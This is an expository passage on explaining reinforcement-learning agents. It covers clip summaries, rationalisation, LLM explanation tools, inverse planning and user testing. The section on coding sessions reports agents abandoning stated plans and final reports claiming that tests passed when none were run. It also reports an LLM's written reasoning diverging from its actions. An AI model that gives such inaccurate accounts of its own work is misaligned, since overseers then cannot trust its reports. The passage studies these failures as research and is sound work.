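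Trajectory attribution asks how much a pattern of behaviour matters. In *TREX*, the agents have two objectives and a setting that controls how much weight each one gets. For HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, the objectives are speed and saving energy. The method has four steps:

1. Record 25 episodes of the trained agent and cut them into overlapping segments of 20 steps.
2. Use a neural network to turn each segment into a list of numbers, and group similar segments into clusters.
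3. Train a copy of the agent on all the segments, then train further copies that each leave out one cluster.
4. Compare the rewards that the copies earn.

With equal weight on both objectives, the results for HalfCheetah were:

| Segments used for training | Reward for speed | Reward for saving energy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| All except cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| All except cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
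| All except cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Without cluster 0, the robot was faster but used more energy, so the behaviour in this cluster presumably saves energy and slows the robot down. In videos of typical segments, the researchers saw small, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in the other two. This matches the measurements for clusters 0 and 2. Cluster 1 fits less well, because its strides also looked fast, but the robot was faster without them.

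The comparison used copies of the agent, and the copy trained on all the segments was already about 10 per cent worse at speed than the original. The table has only one result per copy, so it does not show how much the rewards would vary if the researchers repeated the training. When speed had three-quarters of the weight, leaving out any one cluster changed either reward by less than 5 per cent. This could mean that no single pattern mattered much, or that the clusters did not match the patterns the agent relied on.

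TREX can quantify a strategy, but a person still has to watch the clips and name it. Calling the robot's behaviour "hopping to save energy" rather than "small hops" adds a purpose. The evidence for that purpose is that copies trained without the hops used more energy, but this doesn't show whether the original agent represented the hops as a way to save energy.

### Asking for the missing clips

Any short selection can misrepresent an agent's ordinary behaviour. In the study by Huber and colleagues, each summary had five selected states with ten more on either side, or at most 105 of the 10,000 recorded steps. If such a summary showed a self-driving car only in near-collisions, a viewer could think the car was a reckless driver or, if it escaped every time, an exceptionally skilled one, without seeing how it usually drives. Random clips reflect how often each situation occurs, but they may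 show almost nothing but empty road.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the viewer choose the clips. The viewer uses menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. In a motorway simulation, for example, the viewer can ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. After watching them, the viewer can narrow the search to clips in which the agent stays behind a car throughout.

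The program translates the request into linear temporal logic over finite traces, a formal language for statements such as "at some point" and "never". It then uses an automaton, a simple machine that checks a sequence one step at a time, to find matching clips in a library of recordings. Users can make 30,000 different requests with the motorway menus and nearly 11 billion with the menus for the Atari game Frogger.

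The Frogger agent sometimes moved its frog backwards for no apparent reason. A viewer could ask for clips in which this happens while the road ahead is clear, to rule out that the frog was avoiding a car. A HIGHLIGHTS summary might omit such a step if the agent could correct it with little loss of reward.

In the first of two user studies, people without expertise could understand and write requests. In the second, people with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent and did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. Amitai and colleagues also observed that participants formed their own hypotheses about the agent and confirmed or rejected them.

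The viewer still needs some idea of what to look for, and an expert chooses the menu terms in advance. The search is also limited to recorded behaviour. If every recording of agent A starts on square 3, no request will return the start on square 4 that would distinguish A from D. An empty result means only that the behaviour is missing from the recordings, and the agent might still do it.

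## Explanations in words, including the agent's own reasoning

Viewers of a clip or a graph have to put the explanation into words themselves, but a program can do this for them in three ways. A separate model can learn to talk about the agent's moves as a human player would. A language model can run explanation tools or simulations and report the results. Or the agent may be a language model that writes out its reasoning and plan before it acts. All three could produce the sentence "I'm fetching the key so that I can open the door", but the evidence behind it would differ.

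### Talking like a human player

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) introduced a method that explains an agent's action as a person would have if they had been in control. The researchers accept that these explanations may not reflect how the agent decided, but they are quick to produce and easy for non-experts to follow.

They built a rationaliser for the arcade game Frogger in three steps:

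1. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud and then matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs of actions and remarks.
2. The researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that produces similar sentences for any situation in the game.
3. They trained a neural translation network to turn a state, an action and the state that followed into a sentence.

The network's sentence matched the right rule of the grammar 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always choosing the most common rule. These figures measure how well the sentences fit the situation, but not whether they give the agent's reason, because the only information the network receives about the agent is its move. In the corridor, agents A, B and C all step left from square 3, so the network would receive the same input for all three. If human players usually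 went that way to fetch the key for the door, the network would give that explanation for B's move too, although B is heading for the exit.

In a second experiment, 53 people watched three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalisations, one announced its actions ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. People found the rationalising robot the most satisfying, and one participant felt able to get into its mind. A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), notes that the method works for any type of agent, however it was trained. This is possible because the method never examines how the agent decides.

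### Reporting the results of tools and simulations

*TalkToAgent* gives a language model facts about the agent to report. A coordinator model reads the user's question and picks a tool, and an explainer model puts the result into words. Three more models write, check and repair any code the question requires. The test case was an agent that uses two pumps to control the water levels in four connected tanks.

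| Example question | Type of explanation | What the tool calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Which measurements led to this voltage? | Feature importance | How much each measurement contributed to the action |
| What does the agent gain from it later? | Expected outcome | Simulated future rewards, split by type and by time |
| What if pump 1 were set to 2.5 volts? | Counterfactual action | A simulation that holds this action for a chosen period |
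| What if it acted more cautiously? | Counterfactual behaviour | A simulation with a smoothed version of the agent's actions |
| Why not use a simple on-off controller? | Counterfactual policy | A simulation of a new policy that the language model writes as code |

For a vague word like "cautiously", the language model chooses a number α and the program calculates

new action = previous new action + α·( agent's action − previous new action )

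If the pump is at 2 volts and the agent would raise it to 4, the cautious version with α = 0.3 raises it to only 2.6. The answer therefore depends on α, which the user may never see.

The researchers wrote 90 questions to test the routing. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation for 97.5 per cent of them when its prompt included examples and 96.6 per cent when it didn't. The smallest model they tried, GPT-4.1-nano, was right for 88.7 and 85.0 per cent. Most errors involved requests that fit more than one category, such as keeping the same action. GPT-4.1 also passed the right details to the tool every time.

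The researchers give no such figure for the accuracy of the answers, which they judged by reading examples. The explainer also receives a description of the tanks and an instruction to relate the tool's results to it. This probably makes the answers more useful to an engineer, but a sentence about how the tanks affect each other could come from the description without any support from the results.

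*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXIS, in which the language model selects the simulations to run. AXIS is designed for the same kind of traffic scene as CEMA. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, the language model can remove another vehicle from the simulation or change its behaviour. It reads the result, drafts an explanation and selects the next simulation, for up to ten rounds. In one scene, the car stayed in its lane both when the vehicle beside it did not merge and when that vehicle was absent. This supports the explanation that the car changed lanes to avoid that vehicle.

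The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenes, using another language model as the judge. With all five models, explanations from AXIS scored higher for correctness than those the models wrote without simulations. They helped the judge predict the car's goal with four of the models, but its next action with only two. The judge's predictions had standard errors of about 10 percentage points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The comparison is also biased towards AXIS, because the researchers reported its best-scoring round.

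One result suggests that an ungrounded explanation can be worse than none. The judge predicted the next action correctly 53 per cent of the time without an explanation, 27 per cent with explanations that Llama wrote without simulations, and 64 per cent with explanations that Llama wrote using AXIS.

Language models can also summarise a whole policy. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses one to describe an agent's general habits from recordings of its behaviour. In an expert evaluation, the summaries captured the experts' main insights without significant invention. People preferred the summaries to selected clips and identified the agent at least as well from them. But the recordings show only behaviour. Agents A and D make the same seven moves from square 3, so a summary of those runs could not distinguish them, and a language model with background knowledge of keys and doors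 would probably describe A in both cases.

### Plans written in advance

When the agent is a language model, its policy reads and writes text, including the action. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, for example on software tasks. The agent can write "I'll fetch the key, then open the door" before it moves. Unlike a rationalisation, this text exists before the actions, so nobody can fit it to them afterwards. The model also reads the text at the next step, so the text can influence what the agent does.

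An agent's written reasoning is not necessarily faithful to its actual plan. If training rewards only success at the task, the agent gets no direct reward for describing its plan accurately. A written sequence also has to meet the same three conditions as any other plan, and the network's activations may hold a different plan from the one in the text.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, divided the problem into two steps, from reasoning to stated decision and from stated decision to action. When language models played poker and explicitly labelled their decisions, their actions contradicted the labels only 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model. For two of the models, Wang also tried a program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise". The program reported contradictions in 22 and 26 per cent of decisions, but it often picked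 up options that the models had mentioned and then rejected.

The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance at which calling a bet breaks even), its rule and its decision. In one hand, it put its chance at 42 per cent and the pot odds at 16.7 per cent. Its rule was to raise if its chance exceeded the pot odds by more than 5 points, but it called, describing its hand as marginal.

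Wang examined 653 decisions that differed from a simple reference strategy. In a third of them, Haiku had started from plausible numbers but broken its own rule, almost always by being too cautious. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically cut such cases from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of all decisions. In DeepSeek-Reasoner, such cases made up only 8 per cent of the errors. A reader could therefore trust Haiku's stated decision to predict its next move, but Haiku did not always decide by the rule it had written down.

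### Keeping to a plan over many steps

A plan has to guide more than the next move. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write a plan and then work through the task one step at a time with the plan in view. A run counted as following the plan if every step that a checking program could score appeared in the stated order, even with other actions in between.

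| Tasks | Runs that followed the plan, range across models |
|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42–68% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |

Longer plans are bound to do worse under this rule. If an agent had an 85 per cent chance of carrying out each step, it would complete 44 per cent of five-step plans and 32 per cent of seven-step plans. In ALFWorld, the rate fell much more steeply, from 37–50 per cent for plans of four or five steps to 5–21 per cent for plans of six or seven.

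The percentages are rough. The program and two human annotators judged whether each of 100 ALFWorld runs followed its plan. The program agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was low (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Oota and colleagues also built programs that carry out the plan's structure directly, which is the surest way to make the order of the steps match the stated plan. This doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes. In ALFWorld, agents completed every step of only 30 to 41 per cent of plans that broke the task into subgoals.

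Many coding agents receive a plan from their developers, and a user could easily mistake these instructions for a description of what the agent does. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, checked 21,120 runs, most of them under some version of a standard four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, change the code and test the change. Their score combines the share of phases covered, the share in the right order and a penalty for other kinds of activity:

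compliance = ( coverage × order × fidelity )^(1/3)

An agent that reproduces the fault before looking for the code covers everything but has only three phases in order, so it scores (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91. An agent that finds the code and changes it without any tests scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63.

GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the fault. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often left phases out or changed their order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations. Removing a phase from the plan made agents less successful even when they usually ignored that phase, so a plan can influence an agent that doesn't appear to follow it.

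### What happens in real coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. They reduced each agent's plan, its log of actions and its final report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated

divergence = 1 − (longest sequence shared by plan and log) / (length of plan)

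where the shared steps must be in the same order but need not be next to each other. If the plan is "read, write, run" and the log is "read, write, write", the longest shared sequence has two steps and the divergence is 1/3. The average was 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with a plan and a log, and agents abandoned 27.7 per cent of their stated steps.

Divergence from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. An agent that learns something from a file may have good reason to drop a step. The plan was then a poor forecast, but it may still have accurately described what was guiding the agent when the plan was written. It can also be unclear which plan to check. In 535 sessions the agent produced both a task list and plans in ordinary prose, and the two overlapped only slightly.

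The final reports are explanations written after the event. They mentioned 9.4 per cent of the actions, which is unsurprising because a typical session has 59 actions and a typical report makes four claims. More worryingly, the reports resembled the log when the agent had kept to its plan, but increasingly resembled the plan as the agent departed from it (a correlation of 0.55). A developer who reads only the report could believe that the agent had carried out a plan it had abandoned. Part of this correlation may come from the measure, because a log with few types of action will match any other sequence poorly.

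Some claims had no support in the log. According to one report, all tests had passed, but the agent had not run any in that session. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) gives a similar example from a program called RepairAgent, which wrote that its fix had passed every test, then wrote in the next step that the bug was still there.

### Changing the text to see what it does

Experimenters have to change an agent's written plan to find out whether it affects the agent's actions, because the two could match perfectly even if the plan had no effect. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a locked door. They first interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. On average, the choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When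 the model also stated a decision in the text, it typically did so 523 tokens (words or parts of words) after the choice had stopped changing. Much of the reasoning may therefore elaborate on a choice the model would already have made.

The researchers then combined the map from one situation with the model's reasoning from another, in which it had moved differently. On average, the model gave a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made on that map. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice nearly always changed its move, unless it was already very confident. So the text does influence the action, sometimes even when it describes the wrong situation. But the model doesn't always act on information it can report. In three cases it walked into a wall although, when asked separately,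 it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a similar weakness and a way to reduce it. When a model was given a plausible but wrong reason for choosing the worse of two household actions, it followed that reason 81.75 per cent of the time. Training it to evaluate actions reduced this to 28.25 per cent. A model that follows any reason it reads is easy to steer, and its text clearly affects its behaviour, but that behaviour then depends heavily on whether the text is sound.

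Cutting out part of an agent's written reasoning can exaggerate how much that text matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Shortening the model's reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning still moved decisions towards those the model made with the full text. The content therefore had a modest effect, and some of the changes came from disturbing the format.

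These experiments changed the reasoning behind single decisions. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, removed a whole plan. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a list of steps for a household task, replayed the same run without the list, and compared the model's activations before each action:

contrast = 1 − cos( h_with plan, h_without plan )

The contrast is 0 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction. It averaged 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, which could mean that the plan lost most of its influence after one step. However, both versions contained the agent's later notes, which could repeat parts of the plan, and the version without the plan was shorter. In another model, Qwen3, the contrast grew over time.

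In a separate test, Llama completed 56.7 per cent of runs with its full history and 22.0 per cent when the researchers deleted older messages. It completed 20.7 per cent when they kept the plan but deleted the rest, so the plan alone was not enough to guide the agent.

### Fluent text and testable plans

In a 2022 survey, Milani, Topin and colleagues warned that plausible but invalid rationalisations may increase people's trust in an agent without reflecting how it makes decisions. The experiment with the three robots illustrates this risk, since the most satisfying text contained no information about how the robot chose its moves. Modern language models make the problem harder to notice because they have enough general knowledge to supply a sensible purpose for almost any action, and their unfaithful explanations can read as smoothly as faithful ones.

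A stated plan implies predictions about the agent's behaviour, which people can test. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes one such test. The experimenter changes the factors that the reasoning presents as decisive and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

Suppose agents A, B and D could write, and before moving from square 3 each wrote, "I'll fetch the key because I need it to open the locked door."

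| Test | What the text predicts | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | It fetches the key, then goes to the door | Yes | No, it leaves by the exit | Yes |
| Give it the key at the start | It goes right | Yes | No | No, it still visits the key's square |
| Unlock the door | It goes right | No | No | No |

Watching the run is enough to show that B's text is false, but showing that D's is false takes an intervention. The last test also shows a flaw in A's explanation, because A fetches the key even when the door is unlocked. A's sentence correctly describes what the key is for, but does not predict what A does when it no longer needs the key.

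## How people infer a course of action from what they see

People who watch an agent usually form an explanation before anyone gives them one. Someone who sees agent A walk left, pick up the key and turn round will probably guess that it is heading for the door. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes such guesses as planning in reverse. The observer works out the goal from the actions, assuming that the agent acts sensibly, whereas a planner works out which actions would achieve a given goal.

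### From actions to a goal

The observer needs a list of possible goals, a prior (how likely each goal seemed beforehand) and an idea of what an agent with each goal would do. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) · P(goal) / P(actions)

The left side is the probability of the goal once the observer has seen the actions. P(actions) is the total probability of those actions across all the goals on the list, and dividing by it makes the goals' probabilities add up to 1.

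Suppose an observer knows that the agent on square 3 is either A, which needs the key to open the door, or B, which is heading for the exit. The observer assumes that each agent makes its expected move with probability 0.9 and the opposite move with probability 0.1.

| Moves seen | Probability if it is A | Probability if it is B | Chance of A, 50% prior | Chance of A, 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
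| Left, left | 0.81 | 0.81 | 50% | 20% |
| Left, left, right | 0.729 | 0.081 | 90% | 69% |
| Left, left, right, right | 0.656 | 0.008 | 99% | 95% |

The first two moves don't help the observer tell the agents apart, because both would make them. The third is nine times as likely for A as for B, so an observer who started at even odds would now be 90 per cent sure that the agent is A. An observer who started at 20 per cent would be only 69 per cent sure, because 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69.

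The same beliefs give a prediction of the next move. The observer works out what each agent would do and weights the answers by how likely each agent now is:

P(next action | actions) = Σ P(next action | goal) · P(goal | actions)

After the turn, the observer with the even prior expects another step to the right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the more sceptical observer expects it with probability 0.65.

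Agent D, which earns its reward by visiting both squares, makes the same seven moves as A. If an observer considers A nine times as likely as D before the run, A is still nine times as likely afterward. Most people know what keys and doors are for, so they would probably start with a strong prior for A and feel that the run had confirmed it.

The figure of 0.9 is also an assumption about the agent. Baker and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β · value), where the value is higher for shorter routes to the goal and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. If each step lowers the value by 1 and every wrong step adds two steps to the route, a β of 1.1 gives the expected move a probability of 0.9. An observer who thinks the agent is more erratic learns less from each move. With a β of 0.5, the probability is 0.73, and A's turn raises an even prior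 only to 73 per cent.

### Three readings of a sudden turn

Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand and be heading to her next goal. Agent A's turn on square 1 has the same three possible explanations, but only the third, that A has finished one goal and is heading to the next, fits what A is doing.

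The researchers built a model of the observer for each reading. In one, the agent has a single fixed goal and any detour is noise. In another, the goal can change after any step. In a third, the agent can have a subgoal on the way to its final goal. For comparison, they added a simple rule that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes with three marked goals and, whenever the animation paused, rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the average ratings.

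| Model of the observer | Judging during the run | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Subgoal possible | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last-move rule did nearly as well as the best model because most of the paths pointed clearly to one goal. The informative mazes had a gap in a wall that offered a short cut to the lower of two goals. When the dot went round the wall instead, its latest moves fitted both goals equally well, but people rated the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one because the dot had not taken the short cut. If the dot then turned towards the lower goal, they changed their minds at once.

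These correlations show that people's inferences in simple mazes are, on average, similar to the model's, but not that people would be right about a trained agent. The cover story in the first experiment also told participants that every dot was moving towards a goal, so they didn't have to consider that a dot might not have one.

### A bias towards predictable plans

The corridor has one sensible route to each goal, but larger tasks have more than an observer can check. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, describe a robot that has to collect three parts to build a key for either an orange or a green door. The robot takes a route that would be needlessly long if it wanted the orange key, so an observer reasoning strictly would conclude that it wants the green one. People often choose orange anyway. Nakahashi and Yamada attribute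 this to people considering only a few plans, the ones that are easy to predict.

The full inverse planning model considers every plan that could achieve a goal:

P(actions | goal) ∝ Σ P(actions | plan) · P(plan | goal)

For each plan, the model uses P(actions | plan), which is how likely the agent would be to act this way if it had chosen that plan at the start. Nakahashi and Yamada replace this with P(plan | actions), which is how likely the plan is given the path so far. They calculate it from the distance the agent would still have to travel, so a plan with less distance left gets more weight.

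Forty-seven people in Japan took part in a test of both models. In each of nine tasks, they saw part of an agent's path as it collected coloured shapes to assemble a product, then rated four possible products on a seven-point scale. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the predictability model (0.916) than with the full model (0.765). The full model tended to fit worse when the agent had more types of part left to collect, but the predictability model did not.

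Because the researchers designed the tasks to make the two models favour different products, the gap doesn't show how often the bias would mislead someone in an ordinary task. A few participants matched the full model better. Still, a network may learn an efficient route that no person would think of, and observers are likely to overlook such a plan.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Inverse planning is a mathematical version of folk psychology, the everyday habit of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. A typical explanation of this kind is "It went left because it wanted to open the door and knew that it needed the key." In a 1944 animation by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, three simple shapes move around a screen, and nearly everyone who watches it talks about what the shapes want, believe and feel.

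The psychologist Bertram Malle argues that people first decide whether an action was intentional and then choose how to explain it. For an intentional action they usually give reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires behind it. They may instead give the background to those reasons, such as someone's upbringing, or say what made the action succeed. For unintentional behaviour they give causes. The sentence about wanting to open the door gives a reason, "It trained in a corridor with a locked door" gives background, and "its rule is to go left without the key" gives a cause. All three could describe agent A, but only the sentence that gives a reason implies that A had the door in mind.

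Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (*Can You See How I Learn?*, 2025) studied what people infer when they watch an agent learn. Nine participants watched recordings of a Q-learning agent crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and said aloud what they thought was happening. The researchers sorted the participants' remarks into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. Some participants thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety.

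This study encouraged participants to describe the agent in human terms, because the figure on the ice looked like an elf and one question asked what was going on in the agent's "brain". In a second study, with 34 people, the researchers presented the agents as a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushes a box of medicine, and explained the rewards in advance. Participants watched clips from early, middle and late in training and answered a question on each theme.

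| Theme | What people inferred about the robots |
|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task; doing it quickly, accurately or safely; learning about the surroundings; no goal |
| Knowledge | What the task requires; how to carry it out; where things are; no knowledge |
| Decision making | Trial and error; past experience; expected outcomes; no decisions |
| Learning mechanisms | Exploration; feedback; reasoning; no learning |

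People's ratings of the robots' progress followed the actual learning curves, but their explanations of how the robots worked were less reliable. The cleaning robot was a tabular Q-learning agent, which doesn't work out paths, yet some people said it was calculating the right path to the dirt. Observers attributed machine learning or reinforcement learning mechanisms to a robot in only eight cases.

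The four themes came from the first study, and the second study used direct questions about each one. The second study therefore shows that people can readily answer such questions, but not that they would think in these terms unprompted. One researcher did most of the coding, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between coders.

### When sensible action is the wrong assumption

Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review of research on human decisions, that the rational decision-maker is an inaccurate model of how people choose but predicts fairly well how they interpret the choices of others. Assuming that a trained agent acts rationally can fail because its real goal is not among those the observer considers, or because it pursues a familiar goal badly.

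An unusual reward can give an agent a goal that observers do not consider. The Crafter agent that kept walking into lava lost reward for poor health but not for dying. An observer who did not know this would probably call it incompetent, because few people would list "avoid small health penalties, even by dying" among its possible goals. Shortcuts learned in training cause a similar problem. The CoinRun agent was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" predicted the same moves. Anyone who knew the game would have favoured "get the coin", and watching more videos of the same kind of level would not have corrected them.

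The second kind of failure can make an observer very confident and wrong. Suppose somebody unlocks the door, and an observer who knows this watches agent A from square 3. The observer is 95 per cent sure that A wants to open the door and gives 5 per cent to the possibility that it collects keys for their own sake. An agent that wanted to open the door would now go right, but A still goes left twice to fetch the key. Two such moves have a probability of 0.1² = 0.01 for an agent that wants the door and 0.9² = 0.81 for one that wants the key, so the chance of the door falls to

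0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81) = 0.19

The observer has applied Bayes' rule correctly but is now 81 per cent sure of the wrong goal, because they did not consider the true explanation, which is that A is following a rule it learned when the door was locked.

Psychologists would call A's behaviour a habit. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes model-free learning as an influential account of human and animal habits. It cites a classic experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food and then learned, away from the lever, that the food made them ill. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, while those with extensive training carried on.

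Gershman and colleagues tested whether observers take other people's habits into account. They showed 264 people a map on which someone took the same route either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. Of those who saw two trips, 94 per cent predicted that the person would take the shortcut, compared with 86 per cent of those who saw eight. Observers therefore allowed for habit, but only a little. In an earlier study of virtual mazes, most participants overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions.

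When the researchers revealed that the person had stuck to the old route, many participants mentioned habit or routine in their explanations (43 per cent after two trips and 57 per cent after eight). So they had the concept of habit but rarely used it to predict the route. In a second experiment, the researchers raised the possibility of a habit and asked how likely it was to determine the route. The average estimate was still below 50 per cent after 20 days of commuting.

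Participants in these studies judged an imagined human commuter, who might well have noticed the new shortcut. Agent A can't do this unless it learned to in training. Observers who expect a trained network to be as flexible as a person are likely to overestimate its flexibility even more.

### Behaviour that shows where it is going

Designers can make an agent easier to understand by changing how it behaves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of behaviour. Behaviour is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer it. The two can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for one of two neighbouring cups, the predictable motion is a straight line, but curving away from the other cup would show sooner which one it is reaching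 for.

Agent A's first two moves are predictable but not legible, because B would make them too. In a corridor one square wide, A can't avoid this. Suppose instead that the corridor has two rows, with the exit at the left end of the upper row and the key near the left end of the lower one. If A starts in the upper row, it has to move down at some point to reach the key, and every order of moves takes equally long. If it moves down first, an observer can immediately tell that it isn't heading for the exit.

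*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes agents rewarded for legibility. At each step, they earn more if their action makes the true goal more probable under Bayes' rule. In grid-world tests in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022), ordinary agents headed for a wall next to their goal and followed it, while legible agents chose a wall that pointed to only one goal.

Legible behavior can take longer. In an example from *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the observer can see only one row of a room. An agent with a goal on the left goes to the leftmost visible square and returns to it several times before continuing to the goal. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that people inferred a robot's goal better when its motion departed from the expected path, up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the motion confused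 them and they became less confident about what the robot intended.

People can misread an agent's goal even when it acts optimally. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, animated a robot whose reward depended on helping a small cheese cube reach a coloured tile. In one scene the cube got there by itself, so the robot's best action was to leave it alone, which made the robot look indifferent. The researchers then searched for animations that would lead an inverse planner to infer that the robot was helpful. Viewers of these animations were nine times as likely to identify the relationship between the two characters correctly. Unlike a real robot, the program could choose the starting positions and whether a move succeeded.

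The same program can produce a robot that seems helpful for half the scene and then turns out to be hindering the cube. Legible behaviour can therefore mislead people if the goal it conveys is not the agent's real one. Making behaviour legible also changes the agent's policy, so the new behaviour does not explain the original policy.

### Correcting the observer's picture of the task

Sometimes the observer reasons well about the agent but has a false belief about the task. For example, someone who thinks the door is unlocked will understand agent A's detour once they learn it is locked.

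Researchers in automated planning call this kind of correction model reconciliation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the original method, which compares two models of the task, the system's and the user's:

1. List the differences between the two models.
2. Apply some of the corrections to the user's model and check whether the system's plan now has the desired property, such as being the best one available.
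3. Repeat with other sets of corrections until one works, and give that set as the explanation.

A minimal explanation leaves out unnecessary corrections, so it can ignore the observer's mistake about the colour of the door. But it may fail once the observer learns more. Suppose the observer doesn't know about a second key on square 4, which doesn't fit the lock. "The door is locked" is enough to justify going left until the observer notices this nearer key. A monotonic explanation is one that no further true information can overturn, so here it would also include the fact that the key on square 4 doesn't fit.

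According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), participants in studies with maps understood such explanations and considered them necessary. But a plan may have several minimal explanations, and users value some more than others.

The original method also assumes the system has an exact model of the user's beliefs, which *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls a strong assumption. One way to relax this assumption is to find corrections that work for several possible user models at once. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) instead collects users' feedback on individual actions and trains a model to predict how an explanation would change their judgement.

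Model reconciliation is harder to apply to trained agents because it relies on the plan being a good one in the system's own model, and a model-free agent has no such model. An explainer might use the agent's training environment instead. This works for agent A as long as the door is locked. Once somebody unlocks it, A still fetches the key, and an explainer relying on the training environment would tell the observer that the door is locked. A's behaviour would then look sensible, but only because the observer had been given a false belief in place of a true one. No true statement about the corridor can make A's detour the best route, so the explanation has to be about the agent and how it was trained.

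## How explanations are misread, and how to test for it

An explanation can be correct and still leave someone with a false idea of the agent. For example, Agent D's saliency map correctly shows that both the key and the door affect its choice of move. Someone who concludes from the map that D needs the key to open the door has misread it. Researchers can only find out how often this happens by testing people, and few do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), of which only 16 included a user study.

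### Four errors and a test for each

People can go wrong about an agent in at least four ways, and each calls for a different test.

| Error | Example from the corridor | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Thinking that D wants to open the door | Choose the agent's goal from a list | How the agent pursues the goal |
| Wrong next steps | Expecting A to go right once somebody has unlocked the door | Predict the agent's next action or actions | Whether the person knows what the actions are for |
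| A plan where there is none | Thinking that A works out its whole route before it moves | Tell an agent that plans from one that follows a fixed rule | Whether people relied on some other difference between the agents |
| Misplaced confidence | Being sure of any of these | Compare confidence with accuracy | Whether the person has learned anything |

To test goal identification, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different rewards, so they know each agent's goal. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) points out that this takes extra work and that the explanation can't state the goal, because that would give the answer away. Knowing the goal also isn't enough to predict behaviour, since A goes to the key even when the door is unlocked.

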